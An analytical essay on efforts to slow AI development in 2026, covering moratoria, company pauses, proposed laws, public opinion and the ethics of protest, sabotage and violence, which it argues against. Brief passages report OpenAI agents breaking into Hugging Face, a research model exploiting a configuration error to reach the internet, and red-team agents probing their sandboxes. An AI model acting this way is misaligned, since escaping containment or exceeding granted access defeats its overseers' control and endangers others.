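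Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) argues that a permanent local ban on data centers would almost certainly fail in court because it would exclude a lawful use of land. A temporary moratorium is easier to defend, although developers can still challenge how a town adopted it. Moreno Valley, California, is considering a permanent ban anyway and has paused approvals for 45 days in the meantime, according to KVCR News' *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development* (2026). San Francisco and Oakland have also adopted 45-day pauses. In September, California enacted seven laws that set conditions for building data centers but do not stop it, according to Legal 500's *Pause Or Playbook?* (2026).

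The number of moratoriums reflects how widespread the opposition is, but not how much it has slowed AI, because a restricted activity can move to a place or company that the restriction doesn't reach. This movement is called leakage. If a state blocks 1,000 megawatts of data centers and developers build 800 of them on time elsewhere, the state has delayed only 200. Developers can also avoid restrictions by planning a site just below New York's 50-megawatt limit or describing their project vaguely. Cuyahoga County, Ohio, advises towns to watch for applications that mention only "light industrial" use. Leakage should decrease as more states restrict data centers, because developers will have fewer places to go, but they can still build abroad.

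A moratorium on new data centers also does not change how companies use the ones they already have. Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, stress the need to hold companies accountable. A town can reasonably pause construction over its water or electricity bills, but a resident who fears superintelligence should not expect much from the pause.

### Pressure from employees

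In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a policy group, counted over 1,300 signatories (IFP). The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

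The letter helped make slowing AI a respectable position among people who build it. In September, Amodei used its language in his essay, and Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. The letter was not the only cause, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that same July. The signers also asked more of the government than of their employers, which may be why Altman could support the letter and say that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

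Employees have more leverage when a company needs them, but others may take over the work they refuse. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire, but other companies, including Palantir, continued the work. Employees may already be losing some of their leverage to AI. Anthropic said in June that its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's code, though people still decide what to build and check the results.

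### Pauses by the companies themselves

OpenAI suspended some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, and again in September when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

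OpenAI used the 11-day pause to improve its security. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. But *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs to them, so the public had to take the company's word that it was ready to resume training.

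Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve its successors, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied in January, but he describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

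*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, reports that he considers a six-week delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If these figures are right, six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. The United States could therefore be somewhat cautious without falling behind, but Anthropic has less room to delay without falling behind its American rivals. The same account says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

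Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a short delay need not ruin a company.

Companies might do more by agreeing to stop together. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, described four ways to do this. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or promise each other to pause under certain conditions. They could hire a common auditor and all stop if any of their models failed the auditor's tests, or the law could require them to stop. The first option does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, and the next two may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei also says that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

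AI companies may not be the right ones to set the pace of AI, even if they are sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei proposes to slow a race his own company is winning, and doubts that the industry should police itself. OpenAI argued similarly in June that democratic processes, not any one company, should set the pace.

### National law

A law could bind companies that would not slow down voluntarily. In December 2026, Congress had two main kinds of proposal before it, and neither had become law. The stricter was a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The other was a speed limit of the sort Amodei recommends.

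In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. He suggests that developers should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop more capable ones, although they could use it for safety work immediately. Regulators could also block models that became more capable without becoming correspondingly safer. He does not say what thresholds regulators should use.

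A waiting period would matter most if AI began to improve itself quickly. If developers take six months to produce each new generation, a three-month wait lengthens the cycle to nine months, one and a half times as long. If AI cut the work to one month, the same wait would make the cycle four times as long. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would lengthen a one-month cycle to about a month and a half. These figures overstate the effect, because people and older models could keep doing research during the wait.

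The Trump administration has relied on a voluntary accord instead. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed it. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures might reveal dangerous behavior, but they do not limit how fast companies develop AI.

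Any national limit could also push AI work abroad. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, thanks partly to American chips. Restricting exports of those chips could slow China while American companies slow down. But the restrictions could make China less willing to negotiate, since it would be accepting limits from a country that was trying to hold it back.

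### An international agreement

The most ambitious proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous AI research. People would keep the AI applications that are already safe. Because the members would not trust each other, much of the plan concerns how to verify compliance.

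Nothing of this kind existed in December 2026. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. IFP recommends using talks between them to write joint guidelines on rapid progress and prepare ways to check compliance. These preparations would not slow AI by themselves, but they would save time if both governments later wanted to slow it, and they would be much better than waiting until after a disaster to invent inspections.

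### What earlier restraint achieved

People have held back valuable technologies before. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has credibly shown that one has been born. Those countries gave up little, since few people wanted a cloned child. Limits on altering embryos have held less well. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had helped create gene-edited babies, and a court later sent him to prison. One small laboratory was able to break the norm, although his punishment probably strengthened it.

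Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops had a greater effect and greater drawbacks. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and European farmers still grow very few. Consumer pressure helped because supermarkets could replace modified ingredients and advertise the change. A boycott of AI is harder, since customers often can't tell whether a company has used it. European farmers also gave up possible gains while feeding their animals imported modified soybeans, so some of the production took place elsewhere.

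The harm may have been much greater in poorer countries. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that delays to Golden Rice, which scientists had modified to reduce vitamin A deficiency, had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India in a decade. Opponents were only partly to blame because the rice also had technical problems, but a cautious policy can still cause deaths that its supporters never see.

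Nuclear power has a similar history. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany quickly closed about half of its nuclear capacity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imported electricity mostly replaced it, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from additional deaths due to air pollution. Germany gave up nuclear power, but China and other countries continued to build reactors.

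The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a country can cheat on a ban. The treaty prohibited biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people.

AI is in most respects harder to slow than cloning. Many more people want it, and Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for it. But the largest training runs still need huge data centers, which are easier to find than a germ laboratory. A temporary limit on those runs is therefore more realistic than a general ban on AI.

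### Whether a pause would backfire

In December 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She complained that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it as impossible without trying very hard. She pointed to valuable technologies that people had restrained, including several of those above. She also argued that even selfish competitors could have reason to stop racing if the winner might die along with everyone else, which corresponds to the last column of the table.

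The following March, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The leading companies did not pause. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023), Nora Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, opposed such a pause. She argued that it would slow safety research too, because safety researchers learn by studying advanced models. She also expected it to send AI research to less careful countries, and progress to jump once the pause ended.

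Events have supported parts of both arguments. Grace was right that restraint was not unthinkable, since companies that ignored the 2023 letter have now delayed their own models. But those delays have lasted days or weeks, and the US and Chinese governments have not agreed on any limit. Belrose's first objection was strong in 2023. Even Amodei says that a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models. He now considers current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

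Bostrom lists starting too early among the ways a pause could fail, because people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Supporters reply that a pause may have been too early in 2023 but is unlikely to be now. The security flaws that OpenAI found in 11 days support their view, though finding such flaws is much easier than learning to control a superintelligence. A pause that came too early to solve the hardest problem could still allow time to fix simpler ones.

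Bostrom also warns that work could move to less careful developers, or that countries could secretly break an agreement. Supporters answer that these are failures to achieve a real pause, not arguments against one. That answer is too easy, because governments have to choose a policy before they know whether others will follow it, so they must consider the pause they are likely to get as well as the one they want. Supporters' better answer to cheating is that inspectors can watch large data centers, at least while dangerous training still needs them.

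A pause can slow AI even if some of the work moves elsewhere. If developers responsible for four-fifths of frontier progress stop and a quarter of their work moves elsewhere, total progress still falls by three-fifths. But slower progress may not make the world safer. The remaining developers may take fewer precautions, and it could be worse for them to win a slower race than for more careful developers to win a faster one.

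A surge after the pause is harder to prevent. While training is paused, companies may keep buying chips and finding better methods, then use both as soon as the pause ends. Suppose these preparations store up half the progress that would otherwise have happened during a two-year pause. AI would then jump ahead by a year's progress when the pause ended, leaving a lasting delay of only one year. If the preparations stored up all the progress, AI would jump ahead by two years' progress, and there would be no lasting delay. In Gan's terms, such a jump could increase the step hazard, because developers would train a much stronger system with no intermediate systems to learn from.

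Supporters answer that a successful pause would restrict chips and the development of better methods as well as training, and that governments would lift it only once they agreed that doing so was safe. That would reduce the surge, but it would require far more than a six-week delay by one company. Limiting chips alone is a more practical compromise. Governments could track new chips and raise the permitted size of training runs in steps, with safety tests before each increase, so that companies could not suddenly use everything they had stored up. Better methods would still accumulate, since researchers can work on them with ordinary computers.

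## Who has the right to decide, and which means of resistance are permissible

A pause in AI development would impose losses on people who never agreed to it, but development already exposes people to dangers without their consent. Opponents of AI usually start from the complaint that people never consented to these dangers.

### The argument from consent

A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, even if the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life. The argument from consent applies this rule to superintelligence. If building it carries a serious chance of killing everyone, or of putting everyone under rulers they can never remove, its makers are exposing eight billion people to a danger that hardly any of them agreed to. Those people are entitled to object even if Bostrom's calculations are right and building it would lengthen the average life.

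If the rule covered every danger, however small, it would forbid driving, since pedestrians have not agreed to the risk from cars. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable version, in which people's right not to be exposed to danger by others is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving roughly meets this test, because most pedestrians also benefit from cars and the law requires drivers to carry insurance and obey speed limits. Cars killed about 7,300 pedestrians in the United States in 2023, and at that rate a person's risk over ten years is roughly 1 in 4,700. A 1% chance of dying because of AI in the same period would be almost fifty times as large, and no comparable system of rules and compensation exists for it.

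Consent also requires a real chance to refuse. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, describes a report by the institute she leads at King's College London on the British pushback against AI. Seventy per cent of the people surveyed felt they would find it difficult or impossible to avoid AI, and one said that people who stop using AI are still exposed to it. Devlin thinks this raises doubts about whether anyone can meaningfully consent to AI's use. But the finding concerns AI already in phones and workplaces. Electricity is also hard to avoid, and few people feel wronged by it, so being unable to refuse matters mainly when the harm is serious.

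Opponents of delay can also appeal to consent, because people who will die without AI's benefits have not agreed to wait. A writer in the conservative outlet PJ Media asks whether refusing to develop AI that could make astonishing medical breakthroughs would be unethical. One answer is that failing to help someone is less serious than endangering them, so a company that decides not to build superintelligence violates nobody's rights. This answer is weaker for a ban, which stops other people from helping. A dying patient could then make the same complaint as someone whose rescuers the police turned back. The police may still be right if the rescuers would have to drive through a crowd, depending on how likely they are to hit someone and how many people they could save.

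Deciding by unanimous consent is impossible, because if everyone had a veto, one patient could block a pause and one frightened person could block a launch. The rule would forbid both, as Sunstein said of the strong precautionary principle. People can reasonably demand a fair way of deciding together, such as Häggström's call for a solid majority of the world's population. Neither a laboratory nor a protester can meet this demand by deciding alone.

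The other common reply is that no past technology waited for consent. This is mostly true, although British railway companies needed an act of Parliament before they could force landowners to sell. But people could usually change the terms later. An essay in The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, argues that railroad owners deserved the public's fury even though railroads transformed the world, and notes that the terms improved only after that fury. It concludes that a technology's eventual value doesn't justify the terms on which it arrives. Nobody could renegotiate after extinction or lock-in, so agreement has to come before anyone takes those risks.

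The closest precedent, the first atomic test in 1945, is not reassuring. Physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. They were right, but they went ahead without asking the public, who would have died if they had been wrong. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, compares an invention to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. People have rarely made that decision together, though this doesn't prove that they can't.

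### What the public wants

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half thought the same about competing with China, so most Americans don't seem to share the Treasury secretary's view that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead.

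Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still want it developed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans in its September poll wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. This is a reason to doubt that a majority would support a permanent ban on AI, though a ban on superintelligence alone might get more support.

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos. In the poll, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and one-third saw a high risk of human extinction. While 57% said AI was bad for society, 49% said it was bad for them personally. People under 30 were the most negative, with 65% calling AI bad for society.

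Opinion elsewhere is more favorable. In September 2026 Gallup published a survey of at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. Cave reports in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of them. On average, 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI and 41% felt worried, sad or angry, which means many people felt both. More than 90% of respondents in China and Vietnam expected AI to improve daily life, while only 36% of Americans thought it would mostly help rather than harm.

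Gallup carried out the survey with Microsoft, which sells AI, but the wording probably matters more than the sponsor. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) explains that Gallup put two of its questions only to adults who had heard of AI: whether AI would help or harm people in their country, and whether it would make their own daily life better or worse. In Malawi, only 12% of adults had heard of AI, so the answers there come only from that group.

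Pew Research Center asked a different question and got gloomier answers. From February to June 2026, it asked more than 41,000 adults in 35 countries, as well as Americans in two separate polls, whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Many said both equally. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 40% were more concerned than excited in high-income countries and 31% in middle-income ones. Only 14% and 13%, respectively, were more excited than concerned. People look more enthusiastic in Gallup's results because respondents could be curious and worried at once, and curiosity was counted as a positive feeling.

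### The elections of November 2026

Americans also voted on a small part of the question in the midterm elections of 3 November. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, found that restrictions on data centers had passed in 44 of the 45 referendums counted by then. About three-quarters of voters opposed a data center in their own community. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, CBS News' account of its exit polls, found that most self-identified Republicans also opposed one, though they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

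Democrats won both houses of Congress, and some of them credited AI's unpopularity. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that some members of Congress see their success as a mandate to act against large technology companies. Greg Casar, a sponsor of the bill to outlaw superintelligence, called the result an "early tremor" of a larger upheaval over AI.

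The evidence for such a mandate is mixed. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from AI skeptics to AI boosters, and 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans it counted were boosters. But Republicans lost seats for many reasons. They were also much friendlier to data centers on average than Democrats, so most defeated Republicans might have been boosters even if nobody had voted on AI. A fairer test would compare boosters with skeptics in equally competitive Republican seats.

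Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* doubts that AI decided the election. It cites an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and a Gallup poll that ranked them tenth of eleven issues. Exit polls found that over half of voters considered data centers a major factor, but this is consistent with the other polls because an issue can influence a vote without being the main reason for it. Cato also notes that 21 of the successful ballot measures were in Ohio, and that some only required special approval or changed zoning rules. It accepts that communities should make these decisions for themselves but objects to Senator Sanders treating them as grounds for a national ban. Cato is right about this, since someone who votes against a data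 center nearby hasn't voted on data centers elsewhere, let alone on superintelligence.

Money from the AI industry also influenced what voters heard. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First, an Anthropic-backed group that favors stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it supported won. Leading the Future, which favors lighter regulation and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, though many were in safe seats. Because people who profit from AI financed both groups, a victory for either would be an imperfect measure of what the public wants.

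### How much authority opinion carries

Experts know more than the public about how likely AI is to escape human control, but they have no special authority over how much danger other people should accept. Public opinion matters in its own right on that second question. The third of Americans who see a high risk of extinction may be wrong about the risk, but the two-thirds who think AI is moving too fast are also expressing a preference about their own lives. In a democracy, such a large and bipartisan majority is a good reason for legislators to consider slowing AI.

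A poll still cannot replace a decision by a legislature, which has to compare specific policies and answer for the result. People who tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast have not chosen between a 60-day wait for new models and a treaty with inspectors, or said how many delayed medical treatments they would accept. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and debate for several days, could show what the public thinks once it has considered the drawbacks.

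Americans also can't consent on behalf of everyone else. They make up about 4% of the world's population, but their government has authority over most of the leading developers. People in Vietnam have no vote on whether American companies build superintelligence. Their optimism about AI isn't consent either, because Gallup asked them whether AI would help people, not whether they would accept a chance of extinction for its benefits.

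A majority also has limits on what it may do to a minority. If 60% of the world voted to take a 10% risk of extinction, the other 40% would still have a serious complaint. A majority that voted for a pause would also do irreversible harm to a minority, including patients who would die because of the delay. But the survivors could vote to end the pause at the next election, which would be impossible after an extinction. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for decisions that are hard to reverse, and the same reasoning supports a higher threshold for launching superintelligence than for delaying it.

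Majority support alone does not entitle a group of protesters to impose the majority's wishes. Protesters who break the law need a further justification.

### When breaking the law is justified

Marches, boycotts, legal strikes and letters to legislators need no special defense in a democracy. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the usual starting point for illegal protest, describes civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies. In his account, protesters show respect for the legal system as a whole by acting openly and accepting the legal consequences. They may break a law they don't object to, such as the law against trespass, if they can't sensibly break the one they oppose.

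Rawls thought civil disobedience was justified in a nearly just society under three conditions. The protest should address a serious and clear injustice, preferably a violation of basic liberties or fair equality of opportunity. Sincere legal appeals should already have failed, although he allowed that people might not have to try legal means first in an extreme case. And if many groups have equally good reasons to disobey, they should restrain themselves so that their combined protests don't undermine the law. Rawls added that protesters should consider whether their action is likely to work.

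AI protesters have trouble with the first condition. Rawls preferred civil disobedience to target violations of basic liberties, partly because people can recognize them, whereas they disagree in good faith about whether an economic policy is unjust. Reasonable people also disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. But protesters can object that a few companies are making such a large decision without anyone's authorization, which is less disputed.

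Since November, American protesters have also found it harder to argue that legal appeals have failed. They have just won dozens of referendums, and a more sympathetic Congress takes office in January. A protester who expects superintelligence within two years may reply that Congress is too slow. People outside the United States have a better argument, since they cannot vote in the country that regulates most frontier developers.

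Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that Rawls's standard is too narrow. Philosophers have said that people must obey the law because they owe each other justice, fairness and help in an emergency. Delmas replies that the same duties can require them to resist serious injustice, sometimes in ways that are secret, offensive or destructive. Her examples of uncivil disobedience include helping migrants illegally and leaking government secrets. But she says resisters should aim at justice, choose the least harmful course that could work, and respect other people's basic interests, including their lives and bodily safety.

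Her account fits some AI cases better than Rawls's does. An employee who secretly gives a regulator evidence of a hidden danger may not want to act openly or accept punishment, and the public may benefit greatly from the disclosure. But the duty to help in an emergency is clearest when the danger is obvious and the remedy is known, as when a child is drowning. With AI, people dispute both the danger and whether a given act of resistance would reduce it.

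### Blockades and hunger strikes

Members of Stop AI, a small American group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested several of them. They planned to tell the jury that they had to break the law to prevent a greater harm. American courts have usually rejected this "necessity" defense from political protesters, because protesters generally have legal alternatives and can seldom show that their act would have prevented the harm.

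A short blockade with an open exit can meet most of Rawls's conditions if the protesters act openly and accept arrest. It inconveniences employees without threatening them. It does almost nothing to delay AI directly, so its value depends on the attention it attracts. A blockade that trapped people inside or held up an ambulance would be much harder to defend, whatever the protesters intended.

Hunger strikers place the main burden on themselves. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held shorter hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked the head of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. This was a modest request, because a conditional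 promise wouldn't put DeepMind behind its competitors.

A hunger strike on public land usually breaks no law, and it can show that the strikers believe what they say. The objection is that a threat to starve puts pressure on a company without improving the case against the company. If companies gave in to anyone who was willing to die, they would have to obey people with opposite demands. The strikers can answer this objection if they ask only for a meeting or a public statement, but not if they ask one executive to settle a question that everyone should have a say in. Organizers should be careful about whom they encourage, because despair about the future may make the most frightened supporters the most willing to starve.

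### Sabotage and violence

Damage to property can be much less serious than violence against people, and the knitters who took the jack-wires at Arnold broke nothing. Even so, sabotage against AI companies would rarely pass Delmas's test. A data center may serve hospitals and emergency services as well as AI laboratories, so saboteurs cannot easily know whom they will hurt. Corrupted training data could make a system less predictable, which would increase the danger that many saboteurs fear. A company can also respond by moving its work elsewhere and hiding more of it in the name of security. And if saboteurs who act in secret turn out to be wrong, the public can't easily question or stop them.

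Some opponents of AI appear to have gone further. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat by a co-founder of Stop AI. The group said it had already expelled him for assaulting another member and had warned the police and AI companies that he might be dangerous. In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. A few days later, a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect at OpenAI's headquarters, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

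PauseAI campaigns for an international treaty and requires its members to protest peacefully and legally. It condemned the attack on Altman's house and acknowledged that the suspect had posted in its public online chat, but said he had no role in the organization. Stop AI also describes itself as nonviolent, but it accepts civil disobedience.

Self-defense permits serious force only when it is necessary to stop an imminent attack, so it would not justify killing AI executives, even if their work threatens everyone's lives. A killing would not stop AI, because the company would appoint a new head and its competitors would continue, and the victim would not have attacked anyone. A larger possible catastrophe doesn't strengthen the case for violence because, as the arithmetic of delay showed, it makes avoiding any increase in the catastrophe's probability just as urgent as reducing it. An attack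 could increase that probability by discrediting peaceful campaigners or giving governments a reason to move AI work into secret programs.

Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and critics accused him of encouraging violence. He was describing how governments might enforce an international ban, and he has opposed attacks by individuals. The difference matters for the argument from consent because states that enforce a treaty can claim some authority from the people they represent, whereas a lone attacker imposes a dangerous decision on others without asking them. Opponents accuse AI companies of doing the same. An airstrike could still start a war, so the states' authority would not be enough to justify it.

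Bostrom lists extremism among the ways a campaign for a pause could backfire. If people constantly hear that a few executives are about to kill their children, some may conclude that anything is permitted. The attack on Altman's house gives this warning some support, but one suspect's participation in an online chat isn't enough to show that the campaign made him violent. The warning also applies to people inside the industry who have given alarming estimates of the risk, such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. Nobody should have to hide a sincere estimate because a stranger might misuse it. Campaigners can reduce the danger by stating how uncertain their estimates are, suggesting lawful ways for frightened people to act, and reporting threats, as Stop AI did.

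### Whether radical tactics work

Research on other movements suggests that radical tactics harm the groups that use them. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read or watched accounts of protests by movements including animal rights activists and opponents of abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked a highway or vandalized property than when they protested more moderately. Participants also found it harder to identify with the radical protesters, and in five of the six experiments they became less supportive of the cause itself.

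But a radical group can make a moderate one look more reasonable. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two experiments with 2,772 participants, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). People supported a moderate animal rights or climate group more if another group in the same movement used radical tactics. A group with extreme aims but ordinary tactics did not have this effect. Similarly, after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022, researchers found that Britons who became more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organization.

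These results are compatible, because a blockade can make its organizers less popular while helping their moderate allies, but they may not carry over to AI. Friends of the Earth is an old and familiar organization, but many people could confuse PauseAI with Stop AI, in which case the moderates would share the blame. The experiments also measured attitudes shortly after people learned of a protest, not whether a legislature later changed a law.

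Omar Wasow's study of Black-led protests in the United States, *Agenda Seeding* (2020), found that votes in counties near nonviolent protests in the 1960s shifted by roughly two percentage points toward the Democrats, the party then more associated with civil rights. The effect was strongest where the police or white mobs had attacked the protesters. Violence by protesters moved public concern from civil rights toward law and order, and Wasow estimated that it probably helped Richard Nixon win the presidency in 1968. He used rainfall to separate the effect of violence from other causes, since rain keeps people off the streets whatever their politics, but the estimate assumes that rain did not affect the vote in other ways.

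Civil rights protesters had to win over a public that was often hostile to them, whereas most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. AI's opponents instead need to make the issue a higher priority for voters, few of whom rank it first. A disruptive but peaceful protest might help by getting people to talk about AI, while an attack on an executive would mostly get them talking about the attacker.

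## How each side frames the debate

Public discussion of AI helps its opponents only if it brings people closer to their view, which depends partly on word choice. Words like "Luddite" and "race" can lead people to accept a claim that nobody has argued for.

### "Luddite" as an insult and as a badge

In 2026 David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, said on a podcast that AI destroying jobs was "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day", according to NPR's *Get with the times*. Whether the idea is being disproven can be checked, and the evidence is mostly on his side about employment as a whole, but less so about beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI. The word "Luddite" adds only the suggestion that people who predict job losses are afraid of progress. It also doesn't suit a false prediction, because the Luddite croppers of Yorkshire expected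 shearing frames to destroy their trade and were probably right.

Brian Merchant, a journalist who retells the Luddite rebellion in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), told NPR that prosecutors portrayed the rebels as misguided vandals and that business interests soon found the label useful. The label still embarrasses people who share some of the Luddites' complaints. In May 2026, Senator Chris Murphy warned Wesleyan University graduates about an economy that rewards efficiency regardless of how companies treat workers, but he assured them that he was not a Luddite. Salon used his disclaimer to argue that people should reclaim the word.

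Merchant calls himself a Luddite and says the original Luddites opposed technology "being used to exploit people". Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) applies the name to people who refuse to let companies, alone or together with governments, dictate how society uses new technology. This usage is closer to the history than the insult is, but it is too flattering. It fits the Nottinghamshire knitters better than the croppers, who wanted to get rid of the shearing frames no matter how they were used, and it leaves out the death threats and the murder of William Horsfall.

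Merchant's definition also covers too many people. Hardly anyone favors exploitation, so someone could be a Luddite in his sense and still want AI to advance as fast as possible under fair contracts. The Brookings essay proposes rules on how employers monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers, but not slower AI research. If the Luddites had a just cause, that is a reason to let workers bargain over AI, but a pause needs a separate argument.

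### Inevitability and the race with China

Some advocates of rapid AI development describe its progress as inevitable. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that this impression makes the present course harder to contest. People who call AI inevitable often combine the claim that someone will eventually build very capable AI with the claim that it will arrive at today's pace, on terms set by today's companies. The first claim may well be true, but it doesn't support the second. Someone who accepts that superintelligence is coming can still care whether it comes in 2030 or 2045.

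The industry's political spending suggests that it doesn't see its pace as inevitable. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the industry-backed group Leading the Future raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates. The industry would have little reason to spend that much to prevent laws that couldn't affect its pace.

The race with China is a better argument because it gives a reason why slowing down could do harm, but people have used it to support conflicting policies. Transformer traces the argument to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill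 requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan, including as a reason to relax copyright rules. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to win the race, while David Sacks has argued that America wins if Chinese AI runs on American chips. Since people disagree about what winning means, anyone who uses this argument has to say what the two countries are racing toward.

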